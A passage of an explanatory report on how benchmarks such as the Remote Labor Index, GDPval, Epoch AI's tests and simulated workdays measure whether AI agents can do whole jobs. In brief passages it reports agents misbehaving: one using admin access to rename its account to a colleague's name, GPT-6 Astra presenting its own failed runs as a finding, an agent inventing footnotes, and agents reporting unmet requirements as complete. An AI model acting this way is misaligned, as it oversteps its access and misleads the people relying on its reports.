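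The two benchmarks also judge work differently. On GDPval, an agent wins if an expert prefers its work to a professional's, even when neither is ready to send to a customer. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent's work has to match an experienced freelancer's and be acceptable to a client. An agent whose work is usually tidy but sometimes has a serious flaw could do well on GDPval if the experts judge mainly by appearance. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what either benchmark does to prevent this.

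Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and the economy, also attributes the difference between the two suites' results to the content and context of the tasks. The results are therefore compatible. In early 2026, an agent could often write a better report than a professional but could almost never produce an acceptable animation.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The freelance scores have since risen quickly:

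| Reported | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

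Claude Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well above every other model at the time.

The four November figures come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its own model. The page doesn't name the judges or give the budget per project. Since most of the projects are private and Scale runs the human evaluations, Anthropic presumably needed Scale's help to get a score.

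With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about six percentage points either way. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are one project apart, so their order isn't meaningful. But Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects and Fable 5.1 about 43, a difference too large to be explained by chance. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out this result among the model's scores as a large and important gain, and concludes that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

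GDPval's scores are harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares agents' work on the public tasks. It leaves out the professionals' work, so its Elo scores show how agents compare with each other but not with a person. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June, with a score of 1932. On the second version of the test, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5, which must therefore have scored below 1761 on that version. Fable 5's score was lower because the scale had changed, not because it had become worse at office work.

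The best agent also depends on the work. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, although Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. An employer who needs reports and spreadsheets would choose the wrong model if they looked only at the second benchmark.

### How much of the rise came from a better setup?

Agents worked under far more generous conditions in 2026 than in 2025. In the first round, the index developers' own scaffolds gave a model one hour for the whole project, and much of the relevant software wasn't installed. Scale Labs lists a spending limit of $30 per project. By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, the critic, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. The developers had also replaced their scaffolds with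 Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, and added a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs.

Exactly how much these changes added is unknown because the Center for AI Safety changed the setup and the models at the same time, but several comparisons narrow the range.

Claude Opus 4.5 was tested after the first improvements, which included a much longer time limit. It scored 3.75%, compared with 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the old conditions. The difference was four projects, and some of it was presumably due to the better model. More time and software were evidently not enough for the models of that period to score well.

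GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% even with the full July setup. That is less than four points above GPT-5.2, and the gain includes the effects of both the new setup and the newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about four points more than Opus 4.6, but the setup could account for all of that difference.

Claude Fable 5 then scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8 under much the same conditions. Its budget was three times as large, but it also costs more per token, the unit of text that companies bill by. The Center for AI Safety chose the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the difference between the models. A stronger model may also benefit more from a critic and a long time limit, in which case some of Fable 5's score depends on having both.

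The jump from 17.9% to 41.3% looks the most like a real improvement in the model. Both figures appear in the same table, and if Anthropic used the same setup for both, none of the difference comes from the scaffold. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, so the same budget would buy 25% more text, but that seems far too little to more than double the score. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.2 at its "high" effort setting, which is not its highest.

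Better software might still raise the scores. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable. An employer could give an agent the same software as the staff, provided the agent can operate it.

### The AI judge that was too generous

To try to automate the judging, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center then adjusted the judge's pass mark until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' figure of 3.3%.

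The judge did badly on two newer models that it had not seen before:

| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

According to the Center, judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the files in the right program, use it competently and look at the work as a client would. AI models are weak at these skills, so an AI judge misses the same faults as the agent that made them.

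In one bathroom renovation, for example, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a misshapen block without surface textures. A judge who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. Judges had to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover that the picture wasn't rendered from the model.

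The calibration was also weak. People had accepted only about 32 of the four earlier models' 960 deliverables, and the Center matched the judge to that total, but a judge can accept the right number of deliverables without accepting the right ones. The older models' failures were often obvious, such as a missing file or a childish drawing, so the calibration may not have tested whether the judge could tell professional work from work that only looks professional. Newer agents produce more of the latter.

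The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Developers can therefore use such a judge to check whether a new version of an agent is better than the last one, but not to estimate how much work the agent could take over. OpenAI found a milder version of the problem on GDPval, where its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

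The same caution applies to any new score on the Remote Labor Index. If an AI judge had produced the 41.3% and had inflated scores as much as it did in July, the true figure would be between 14% and 18%. The index's standard procedure uses human judges, and nothing suggests that Anthropic departed from it, but a buyer has good reason to ask who judged the work.

### What a perfect score would mean

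A professional would score below 100% on the Remote Labor Index. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same 240 projects, judges would prefer the first freelancer's work on some of them, and a few of the second freelancer's deliverables would probably fail. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is therefore closer to the human level than a comparison with 100% suggests, but we can't say how close without a second freelancer's score.

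An agent that passed every project would be well beyond that level, but Brand and Burnham would not take that result as evidence of end-to-end automation, because the projects are all one-shot assignments. The agent would never have had to find out what the client really wants, respond to comments on a first draft or take account of a company's strategy. The developers also removed confidential details from the files, which may make the projects simpler than the original work.

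Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change professionals' work as coding agents have changed programming. An architect, for example, would spend less time drawing and more time planning, delegating and checking. They compare the three suites to SWE-bench Verified, which tests an important part of a programmer's work, but not all of it.

Mazeika and colleagues accept much of this. They excluded tutoring because it requires a conversation with the client, and project management because it requires a team. An agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at both. But they think a very high score would be evidence about work outside the index. A calculator could replace people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't learn the jobs they moved to next. An AI system that could do all current remote work would probably need general skills much like a person's,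 and could then learn new jobs as they appeared. This argument depends on the agent not having been trained specifically for the test, which is one reason to keep the projects private. The argument is also about all remote work, while the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

Despite these gaps, the Remote Labor Index is probably the best available measure of whether agents can do a wide range of paid work to a professional standard. Someone did each project for a known price, and people judge whether the agent's version is good enough. Mazeika and colleagues found that the projects' completion times were similar to those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Agents also scored low on the index when they were bad at this work and much higher when they improved, so it has been neither too easy nor too hard to be useful.

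Scale AI says it chose freelance work because it shows most clearly what agents can do on their own. A freelance project normally comes with a brief, a price and an agreed result, and the freelancer often knows little else about the client's business. The lack of context that makes GDPval unrealistic for an office employee is therefore much closer to normal for a freelancer.

GDPval covers more occupations and is the better guide to everyday reports, quotes and spreadsheets. APEX-Agents is the only one of the three that requires the agent to find the relevant files among irrelevant ones. An employer could learn more from the suite closest to the work they want done than from an average of all three.

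Some buyers can judge from the deliverable alone whether an agent could replace a professional. A client who pays a designer $200 for a logo isn't hiring an employee and doesn't need the designer to attend meetings. If an agent's logo is as good, the client can buy that instead, and the designer loses the commission.

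## Why do task scores not add up to a whole job?

A client who buys a logo needs only the logo, but the wholesaler employs its clerk for whatever comes up in accounts. A high score on tasks like hers is evidence that an agent could replace her only if several premises hold:

1. Her job is a set of tasks.
2. The evaluation suite is a fair sample of those tasks.
3. The agent scores highly on the suite.
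4. An agent that can do the tasks separately can also do them together.

If all four are true, the agent can do her job. Evaluations measure only whether the agent scores highly. The other three are assumptions about jobs, and people rarely state the last one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* is an exception. It predicts when AI will be able to do several tasks from its author's work, such as moving an article from Google Docs to two websites, and adds that success at these tasks would not mean the author loses the job.

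### What a list of tasks leaves out

Economists usually take their task lists from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of more than 900 occupations. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, or about 20 per occupation. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3.0. All other tasks are "supplemental".

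Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used the O\*NET database. Most of these studies score what AI can do with each task or skill, then combine the scores into one figure for the occupation. Putka and colleagues object that this figure doesn't account for how tasks depend on each other. It also leaves out what psychologists call contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues and volunteering to train new staff, and which O\*NET doesn't list. They expect AI to affect this behavior less than it affects tasks. If so, the studies overstate how much of a job AI can automate.

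A list of tasks leaves out several parts of the clerk's job. Without being asked, she notices that the valve supplier's bills have risen three months in a row and decides that it matters enough to find out why. The warehouse's handover to accounts involves two occupations, but O\*NET assigns each task to only one and doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks. Task lists also omit her good relations with suppliers and what she knows about the Friday deliveries. Nor do they cover accountability, although somebody has to answer for a payment if an auditor asks who approved it.

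A worker also gets better at the job and adapts when it changes. Putka and colleagues left this kind of adaptation out of the 16 measures they propose because researchers disagree about how to define it. The database rates how important broad activities and skills are to each occupation, but these ratings don't describe specific work that a tester could grade.

Agents may still be able to do the parts of a job that task scores leave out. Putka and colleagues' claim about contextual performance is a prediction, and in Barres and colleagues' simulated working days, the average agent did better than professionals on everything except discretion. A task score is no evidence either way about whether agents can do the missing parts.

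Task lists also change. According to *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025), the database's staff find new tasks partly through suggestions from people who do the job, so a task such as "check the agent's matches" can appear only after people have started doing it. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports the economist David Autor's comparison of jobs in 1977 and 2018, in which 64.5% of the tasks that had disappeared were routine and 75.6% of the new ones were abstract. An agent that could do every task on the 1977 list would still have been missing much of the job in 2018.

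### Whether the sample is fair

Two jobs can consist of the same tasks in very different proportions. Bouquet (2026) criticizes measures of AI exposure for treating such jobs alike. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of invoice matching and 20% of supplier disputes. If one clerk spends 80% of her time on matching and the rest on disputes, the agent's score weighted by her hours is 80%. For a colleague with the opposite split, it is 35%. A test suite with equal numbers of both tasks would give 57.5%, which is wrong for both clerks.

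Task statements are also too broad to sample from. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) quotes the first task listed for computer research scientists, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers both fixing a printer driver and designing a new chip. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than 60 narrower tasks for AI research. It also notes that existing benchmarks miss much of a researcher's work, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

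Readers can misunderstand even a well-constructed measure. In the best-known study, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task is "exposed" if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. The study estimates that about 19% of US workers could have half or more of their tasks affected. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, says that when people hear a job is "80% exposed", they imagine 80% of it disappearing. But if AI halved the time needed for every task in a job, the job would be 100% exposed and still require half the original hours of human work.

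### Errors in linked steps

Suppose the November payment run has 20 steps, from opening the invoices to releasing the money, and all of them have to be right. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and its failures are independent, its chance of completing the run is p²⁰, which is 36% if p is 95% and 82% if p is 99%. To complete 95% of runs, the agent would need to get about 99.7% of steps right.

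This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). The pattern of failures matters too. In every row of this table, the agent initially gets 95% of steps right on average:

| Where the 5% of failures fall | Chance that all 20 steps end up right |
|---|---|
| At random, and the agent repairs none | 36% |
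| At random, and the agent repairs half | 60% |
| At random, and the agent repairs four in five | 82% |
| In one run out of 20, where every step fails | 95% |
| On one particular step, which always fails | 0% |

Strong agents already do much better than the first row. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests agents on long workflows across several applications, GPT-5.5 succeeded 85% of the time when it started from the beginning. If a workflow had 60 independent steps, that success rate would require getting about 99.7% of them right, counting any mistakes the agent later repaired as right.

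The agents were much worse at recovering once a run had already gone wrong. When they resumed their own failed runs without any hint of an error, the best models recovered fewer than a quarter of them, and no agent recovered from a planning error. The agents had already failed to fix these errors once, so they presumably fix a larger share of all the errors they make.

Agents are better at fixing errors when software reports them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, although one made 468 rejected attempts to place something on an invalid site before it succeeded with seven. They did worse when no error message prompted them, and tended to forget small steps at the end of a long job. An accounting system that rejects unbalanced entries will still accept a correctly entered payment to the wrong supplier, so an agent would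 have to notice that mistake without an error message.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a case from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

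The same study examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that the agent had made a mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The study included only failed runs, mostly from older systems, and an AI model labeled them, so the figures don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes in general. But they suggest that rechecking the existing evidence could have saved many of these runs.

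Researchers disagree about whether agents also make more mistakes on long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that they don't, and that agents fail long tasks because they rarely catch early mistakes. But in the four experiments of *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, two open models did worse on the same first steps when the task was twice as long. The task was artificial, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. If the effect carries over to office work, testing the 20 payment steps separately would overestimate the agent's success on the whole run.

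Many failures also recur when an agent repeats a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran the same agent on a task several times, all the runs had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. When an agent keeps failing the same step or whole task, it is harder to replace the clerk but easier to divide the work between her and the agent, provided the wholesaler knows which step the agent gets wrong.

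### The hours that stay with a person

Suppose an agent takes over 90% of the clerk's hours and does that work ten times faster, while she does the rest at her usual speed. Forty hours of work then take four hours of her time and 3.6 hours of the agent's. The total is 7.6 hours, so the work is finished about 5.3 times faster. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the hours that the agent takes over, and s is how many times faster it works. Even an infinitely fast agent would leave her four hours of work, so the whole job can't be done more than ten times faster. If she can start on other work while the agent is busy, the two of them can handle up to ten times as much work, because only her four hours limit them. In both cases, the part that the agent can't do limits the gain, however high the agent scores on the other 90%.

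In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. She might spend the time on strategy, and the better, cheaper service might attract more clients. But there might also be less legal work to do, and firms would then need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on demand and on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones.

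### When one weak task spoils the rest

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which every task has to go well. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the output is the product of the quality of each task:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If an agent does nine tasks perfectly and scores 0% on the tenth, its average score is 90% but its output is worth nothing. If it scores 50% on the tenth, its output loses half its value.

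Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to a worker with a fixed number of hours. The quality of each task she does is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes over k of her n tasks, she divides her h hours among those that remain. With a for her productivity and θ for the machine's quality, output rises if:

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (ah/n)ⁿ

Suppose the clerk has four tasks, spends ten hours on each and does each at a quality of 1, so her output is 1. An agent takes over two of them at a quality of 0.7. She now has 20 hours for each of the other two, and their quality doubles. Output is 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 × 2 = 1.96, almost twice as much as before, even though the agent is worse than she is at those tasks. If the agent's quality were 0.5, output would stay at 1, and at 0.4 it would fall to 0.64.

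In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise a worker's income because the tasks she keeps become more valuable. They conclude that averaging task scores will overstate how many workers AI displaces if tasks depend on each other in this way.

The result relies heavily on the assumption that more time means better work. A lawyer's strategy may well improve with twice the time, but once the clerk has settled a dispute with the valve supplier, ten more hours on it will achieve nothing. If her quality stays at 1, the agent's two tasks, each done at a quality of 0.7, reduce the output to 0.49, and the wholesaler would do better to leave those tasks with her or wait for a better agent.

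Quality doesn't always multiply across tasks either. A badly done task spoils the rest if the employer needs every task done, if good work elsewhere can't make up for it, and if nobody can cheaply repair it afterwards. In a payment run, for example, sending money to the wrong bank account makes the careful matching before it worthless. But if an agent answers 400 separate supplier queries and gets two wrong, the other 398 answers are still useful, so an average is a reasonable measure.

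The model also suggests that jobs could disappear suddenly. The essay from Imas's newsletter gives the example of a $10 million investment to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the employer still has to pay her, but if it is her last remaining task, the employer saves her whole wage and has a much stronger reason to invest. The essay therefore expresses more concern about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have more exposed tasks but also more kinds of work. By the same logic, a job can become more valuable with each task that AI takes over, until AI can do the last one.

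### Redesigning the work around agents

The agent doesn't have to fit the clerk's job as it is, because much of the clerk's tacit knowledge exists to cope with a process that the wholesaler could change. The clerk needs to know about the Friday deliveries only because the warehouse logs them on Monday, and a scanner that recorded each pallet on arrival would remove that need. If suppliers entered their invoices on a website that rejected any bill for more valves than had arrived, most of the disputes would never start.

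A redesign can even give agents work that people do better, to reduce checking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps. In their model, a person has to check each AI step that stands alone, but can check a chain of AI steps once, at the end.

For example, an agent might succeed 98% of the time at extracting data from an invoice, 90% at choosing the right account and 98% at posting the entry. Suppose each check takes the clerk ten minutes and catches every error, and the agent tries again after a failure with the same chance of success. Choosing the account herself takes her eight minutes, while checking the agent's choice takes 10 / 0.9, or about 11 minutes on average, so she should keep that step if it is considered alone. But then she also has to check the agent's work before and after it, for a total of about 28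 minutes. If the agent does all three steps, she can check them together. The agent gets all three right 86% of the time, so she spends less than 12 minutes on average. The wholesaler should therefore give the agent all three steps, including the one she could do faster herself.

Demirer and colleagues found usage patterns that fit this model. In records of how Claude is used at work, the steps that AI carries out tend to come one after another. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI is more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also does. AI also does less of the work in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. For many occupations, the researchers had to use a language model to order the tasks, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented.

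As the case of the wholesaler's three clerks showed, employers can also cut jobs without fully automating any of them. If ten people do similar work and agents take over 30% of each person's work, the remaining work is enough for seven people, so the employer can cut three jobs.

This calculation assumes that the team can share out the remaining work, that demand stays the same and that the agents need no supervision. If supervision takes 10% of the original hours, the team needs eight people. If each person looks after customers who won't deal with anybody else, the employer may not be able to cut anyone. And if lower prices increase demand by 43%, all ten have a full week's work again. It is also harder to cut posts from a small team. If agents took over only 30% of the three clerks' work, there would be enough left for 2.1 people, so the wholesaler could cut one post but would then be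 slightly short of staff.

New companies can go further, since they have no existing roles to preserve. In *Import AI 464*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects organizations with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy by outcompeting people who work without AI. He accepts that people will find new kinds of work, but bets that AI's useful abilities will grow faster than people can find things they still do better. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since he wrote this. On his view, it hardly matters whether an agent could do the clerk's job, because the wholesaler's new competitor may never create that job.

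History suggests that a redesign can eventually remove an occupation but may take a long time. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* studies AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century. Technology was one obstacle. Another was that almost every other part of the business had grown up around the operators and depended on how they worked. Software is far easier to install than telephone exchanges, so agents will probably spread faster, but a company that has organized its approvals, records and customer relations around people faces a similar problem.

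### When a job-level test misleads

A job-level test measures whether an agent could fill an existing post. It understates the effect on workers when employers can split the work and pool what is left, as in the team of ten, or redesign the process so that nobody needs the parts the agent can't do. Clerical and support teams where several people handle the same kind of case are the most exposed to this.

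It also misses changes in pay. Autor found that losing routine tasks raised pay in some occupations and reduced it in others. When AI takes over the supporting work, people can specialize in what they do best. But pay tends to fall if AI takes over the skilled core of a job, because many more people can do what remains. An agent could therefore lower a clerk's pay even if it could not replace her. Freund and Mann (2025) estimate that changes in the tasks within jobs have large and uneven effects on earnings, apart from any job losses.

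Testing whether an agent could fill a post overstates the effect on jobs when the employer can't easily reorganize, needs a person to be accountable, or gains so many customers from lower prices that it keeps its staff. A partial score can also mislead. An agent that can do 90% of a job's tasks may make the worker more valuable if the last 10% is essential and she does it better with more time. Treating 90% as the share of jobs at risk would then get even the direction of the effect wrong. But if a clerk's remaining work doesn't improve with more time and the business has no additional invoices to process, an agent with the same 90% score could leave most of her colleagues without jobs.

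## What happens when agents get an employer's own work or a whole working day?

Testers can give agents a real employer's regular work and judge the results by the standard for staff, or they can simulate a working day, with colleagues, company rules and new demands that arrive while the agent is busy. Both methods come closer to a whole job than a set of separate assignments does. In late 2026 the best agent completed about 70% of the days in one simulation, but when Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, none met its standard.

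### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI began publishing its Automation Reports in October 2026. Two of its researchers, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham, gave six models 11 tasks drawn from work at Epoch. According to Mantell and Stewart, the tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

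Epoch graded the results by hand, using rubrics that list what it would expect of an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that involves judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

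Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if it had come from a staff member. The 65% score gives partial credit, and with a pass mark instead, the same work would have scored 0%. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work at Epoch.

Rubric items also differ in difficulty, and the models may have met mainly the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

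An experiment like that could satisfy most of a rubric, because the code runs, the results are in a table and the write-up is clear. But its main conclusion is false, so a reader would be better off with no experiment. The rubric items the agent missed can cancel the value of the ones it got right, as in the O-ring model.

Claude Fable 5.1's chart had a milder fault. Although the model had many examples of Epoch's style, it packed so much information into one graph that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Staff could fix the model's chart by deleting things, but someone would have to know what to delete, and that judgment is much of what Epoch pays a designer for.

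The percentage doesn't translate into hours either, since a rubric may have as many items for two hours of interpretation as for eight hours of data collection.

### The task that Epoch removed

One task, chart generation, did reach the standard. Claude Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models reach the standard for each.

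If Epoch drops each task that agents master, the test will always consist of tasks they fail. Agents could then take over half of the work without any model meeting the standard. Epoch could avoid this by publishing a running list of the tasks it has handed over to agents, with the hours that staff used to spend on them.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including two new ones that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. In the same month, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. These results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a complete brief, while an Epoch task also requires the agent to learn the organization's standards from examples. In addition, Epoch had already removed a task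 that agents could do.

### One researcher's job

Epoch AI had tried something similar on a smaller scale in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks, mostly from his own work, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it. He also estimated when an agent would have an even chance of doing each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | What happened | Even chance by |
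|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code made a working site, but many predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | Claude Opus 4.5 got about 40 comments over two rounds, and Ho would still rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site, but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

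The publishing task is tedious but takes Ho only about two hours. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article wasn't sent, and Ho stepped in. This incident would worry an employer most, but a grader that looked only at the final draft would have missed it.

Ho's dates may be too late. He based the first partly on METR's trend and expected agents to manage tasks of about a day by December 2026, but METR's November update already puts the figure at about a week. That is long enough to cover the website, which he guessed would take a person several days. However, Epoch's October test also included building interactive data tools, and none of the leading agents' work was usable as it was, so a longer time horizon was evidently not enough.

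Once agents can do all three tasks, Ho expects to spend his time on other parts of the job. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho thinks this shift can continue for a surprisingly long time, because people often don't discover what else a job requires until the obvious part is done. He expects to hand over large parts of his current work to agents between 2027 and 2029, and to keep the job for a few years after that.

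### Simulated companies

A real employer can offer a tester only a limited number of tasks, and its staff have little time to answer a test agent's questions. Simulated companies avoid both problems. An early example, TheAgentCompany (2024), simulated a software firm with internal websites, a chat system and colleagues played by language models. It had 175 tasks, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% of them at about $4 each. That score is now out of date, but the design influenced later tests.

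*WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each task in that design creates or resets its own environment, so nothing the agent does in one task affects the next. The company contains only the systems and data that the tasks need. It has no history of past operations, and it doesn't give different employees different views of the business. But the wholesaler's clerk works with the results of her own decisions last month, and can't see what the sales team promised a supplier unless somebody tells her.

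ORGWorld, a suite released in December 2026, sets its tasks within a single day. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook has 29 documents, according to *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments. Only its colleagues can complete some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask for them in time and continue its other work while it waits. New events during the day may change what is most urgent. A clerk at the wholesaler would be in a similar position if, while matching invoices and waiting for the warehouse to confirm a stock count, they learned at two o'clock that the bank had blocked a payment due at four.

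Experts reviewed the days, and the developers checked that each one was solvable. Programs grade the agent by checking the business outcomes, whether it did anything prohibited, and whether it acted at the right time. The agent passes a day only if it completes every required duty and breaks no prohibition.

Of the 18 models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen models passed fewer than 20%. The margin of error on each of the top two scores is about 12 or 13 percentage points either way, so the two leaders are not clearly different, but both are far ahead of most of the others.

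The strict pass rule makes differences between models look larger than they are on any single duty. If a day has 20 duties and failures are independent, an agent that passes 69.6% of days gets about 98.2% of duties right, and one that passes 20% of days gets about 92% right. Most of the failing models may have done most of each day's work correctly.

Whether that is good enough depends on which duties Fable 5.2 got wrong. An employer would hardly notice a late reply to a routine question but would dismiss a clerk who regularly paid suppliers without approval, and either mistake would make the whole day count as a failure. To compare Fable 5.2 with its staff, the employer would also need to know how many of the 56 days an experienced person would pass.

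An employee has to work such days one after another. If Fable 5.2 had the same independent chance of success every day, it would complete a five-day week without a failed day about 16% of the time. But in a single company the same failures would probably recur, as they do when agents repeat a task.

### Several duties at once

A full working day is hard for agents partly because many tasks are in progress at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test of three agent systems in which the completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of concurrent tasks rose from 12 to 46. The tasks depended on each other, so an agent had to keep checking whether earlier work was finished and reorder its priorities in every cycle.

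Rates this low suggest that these systems are much weaker than those at the top of ORGWorld, and a strong agent's performance may drop less under load. Still, adding up scores from separate tasks could overstate what an agent can do. An agent that passes each of 46 tasks on its own may do much worse when all 46 are open at once, so an employer should test it with as many open tasks as it will have on the job.

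### Finding out what the work is

In ORGWorld, the agent has to infer some of its obligations from messages and company rules. Two other suites focus on this part of a job. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), the agent gets an employee's workspace and must work out what needs doing and then do it. A generator first builds the organization, with dated employment histories, projects and access rights, and then fills the mail, chat, calendar and files. It derives the correct outcome of each task from the organization's records, including which facts a message must contain and who should receive it, so an agent can fail by sending the right figures to the wrong people.

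*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 software assignments. The agent gets only a short handoff note. The details are spread across workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, who each know only part of them, and some of the evidence conflicts. After the agent changes the software, private tests check whether the new features work.

The two leading models passed about 63% of those tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments (at most eight). The gap was similar at Epoch, where the leading models met 65% of the rubric but produced nothing ready to use.

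Poor communication explains only some of the requirements that agents missed. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no larger share of the assignments. The agents still failed to meet some requirements they knew about.

Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but got only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents didn't follow up. Of the requirements that agents reported to the employer as complete, 31% failed their tests.

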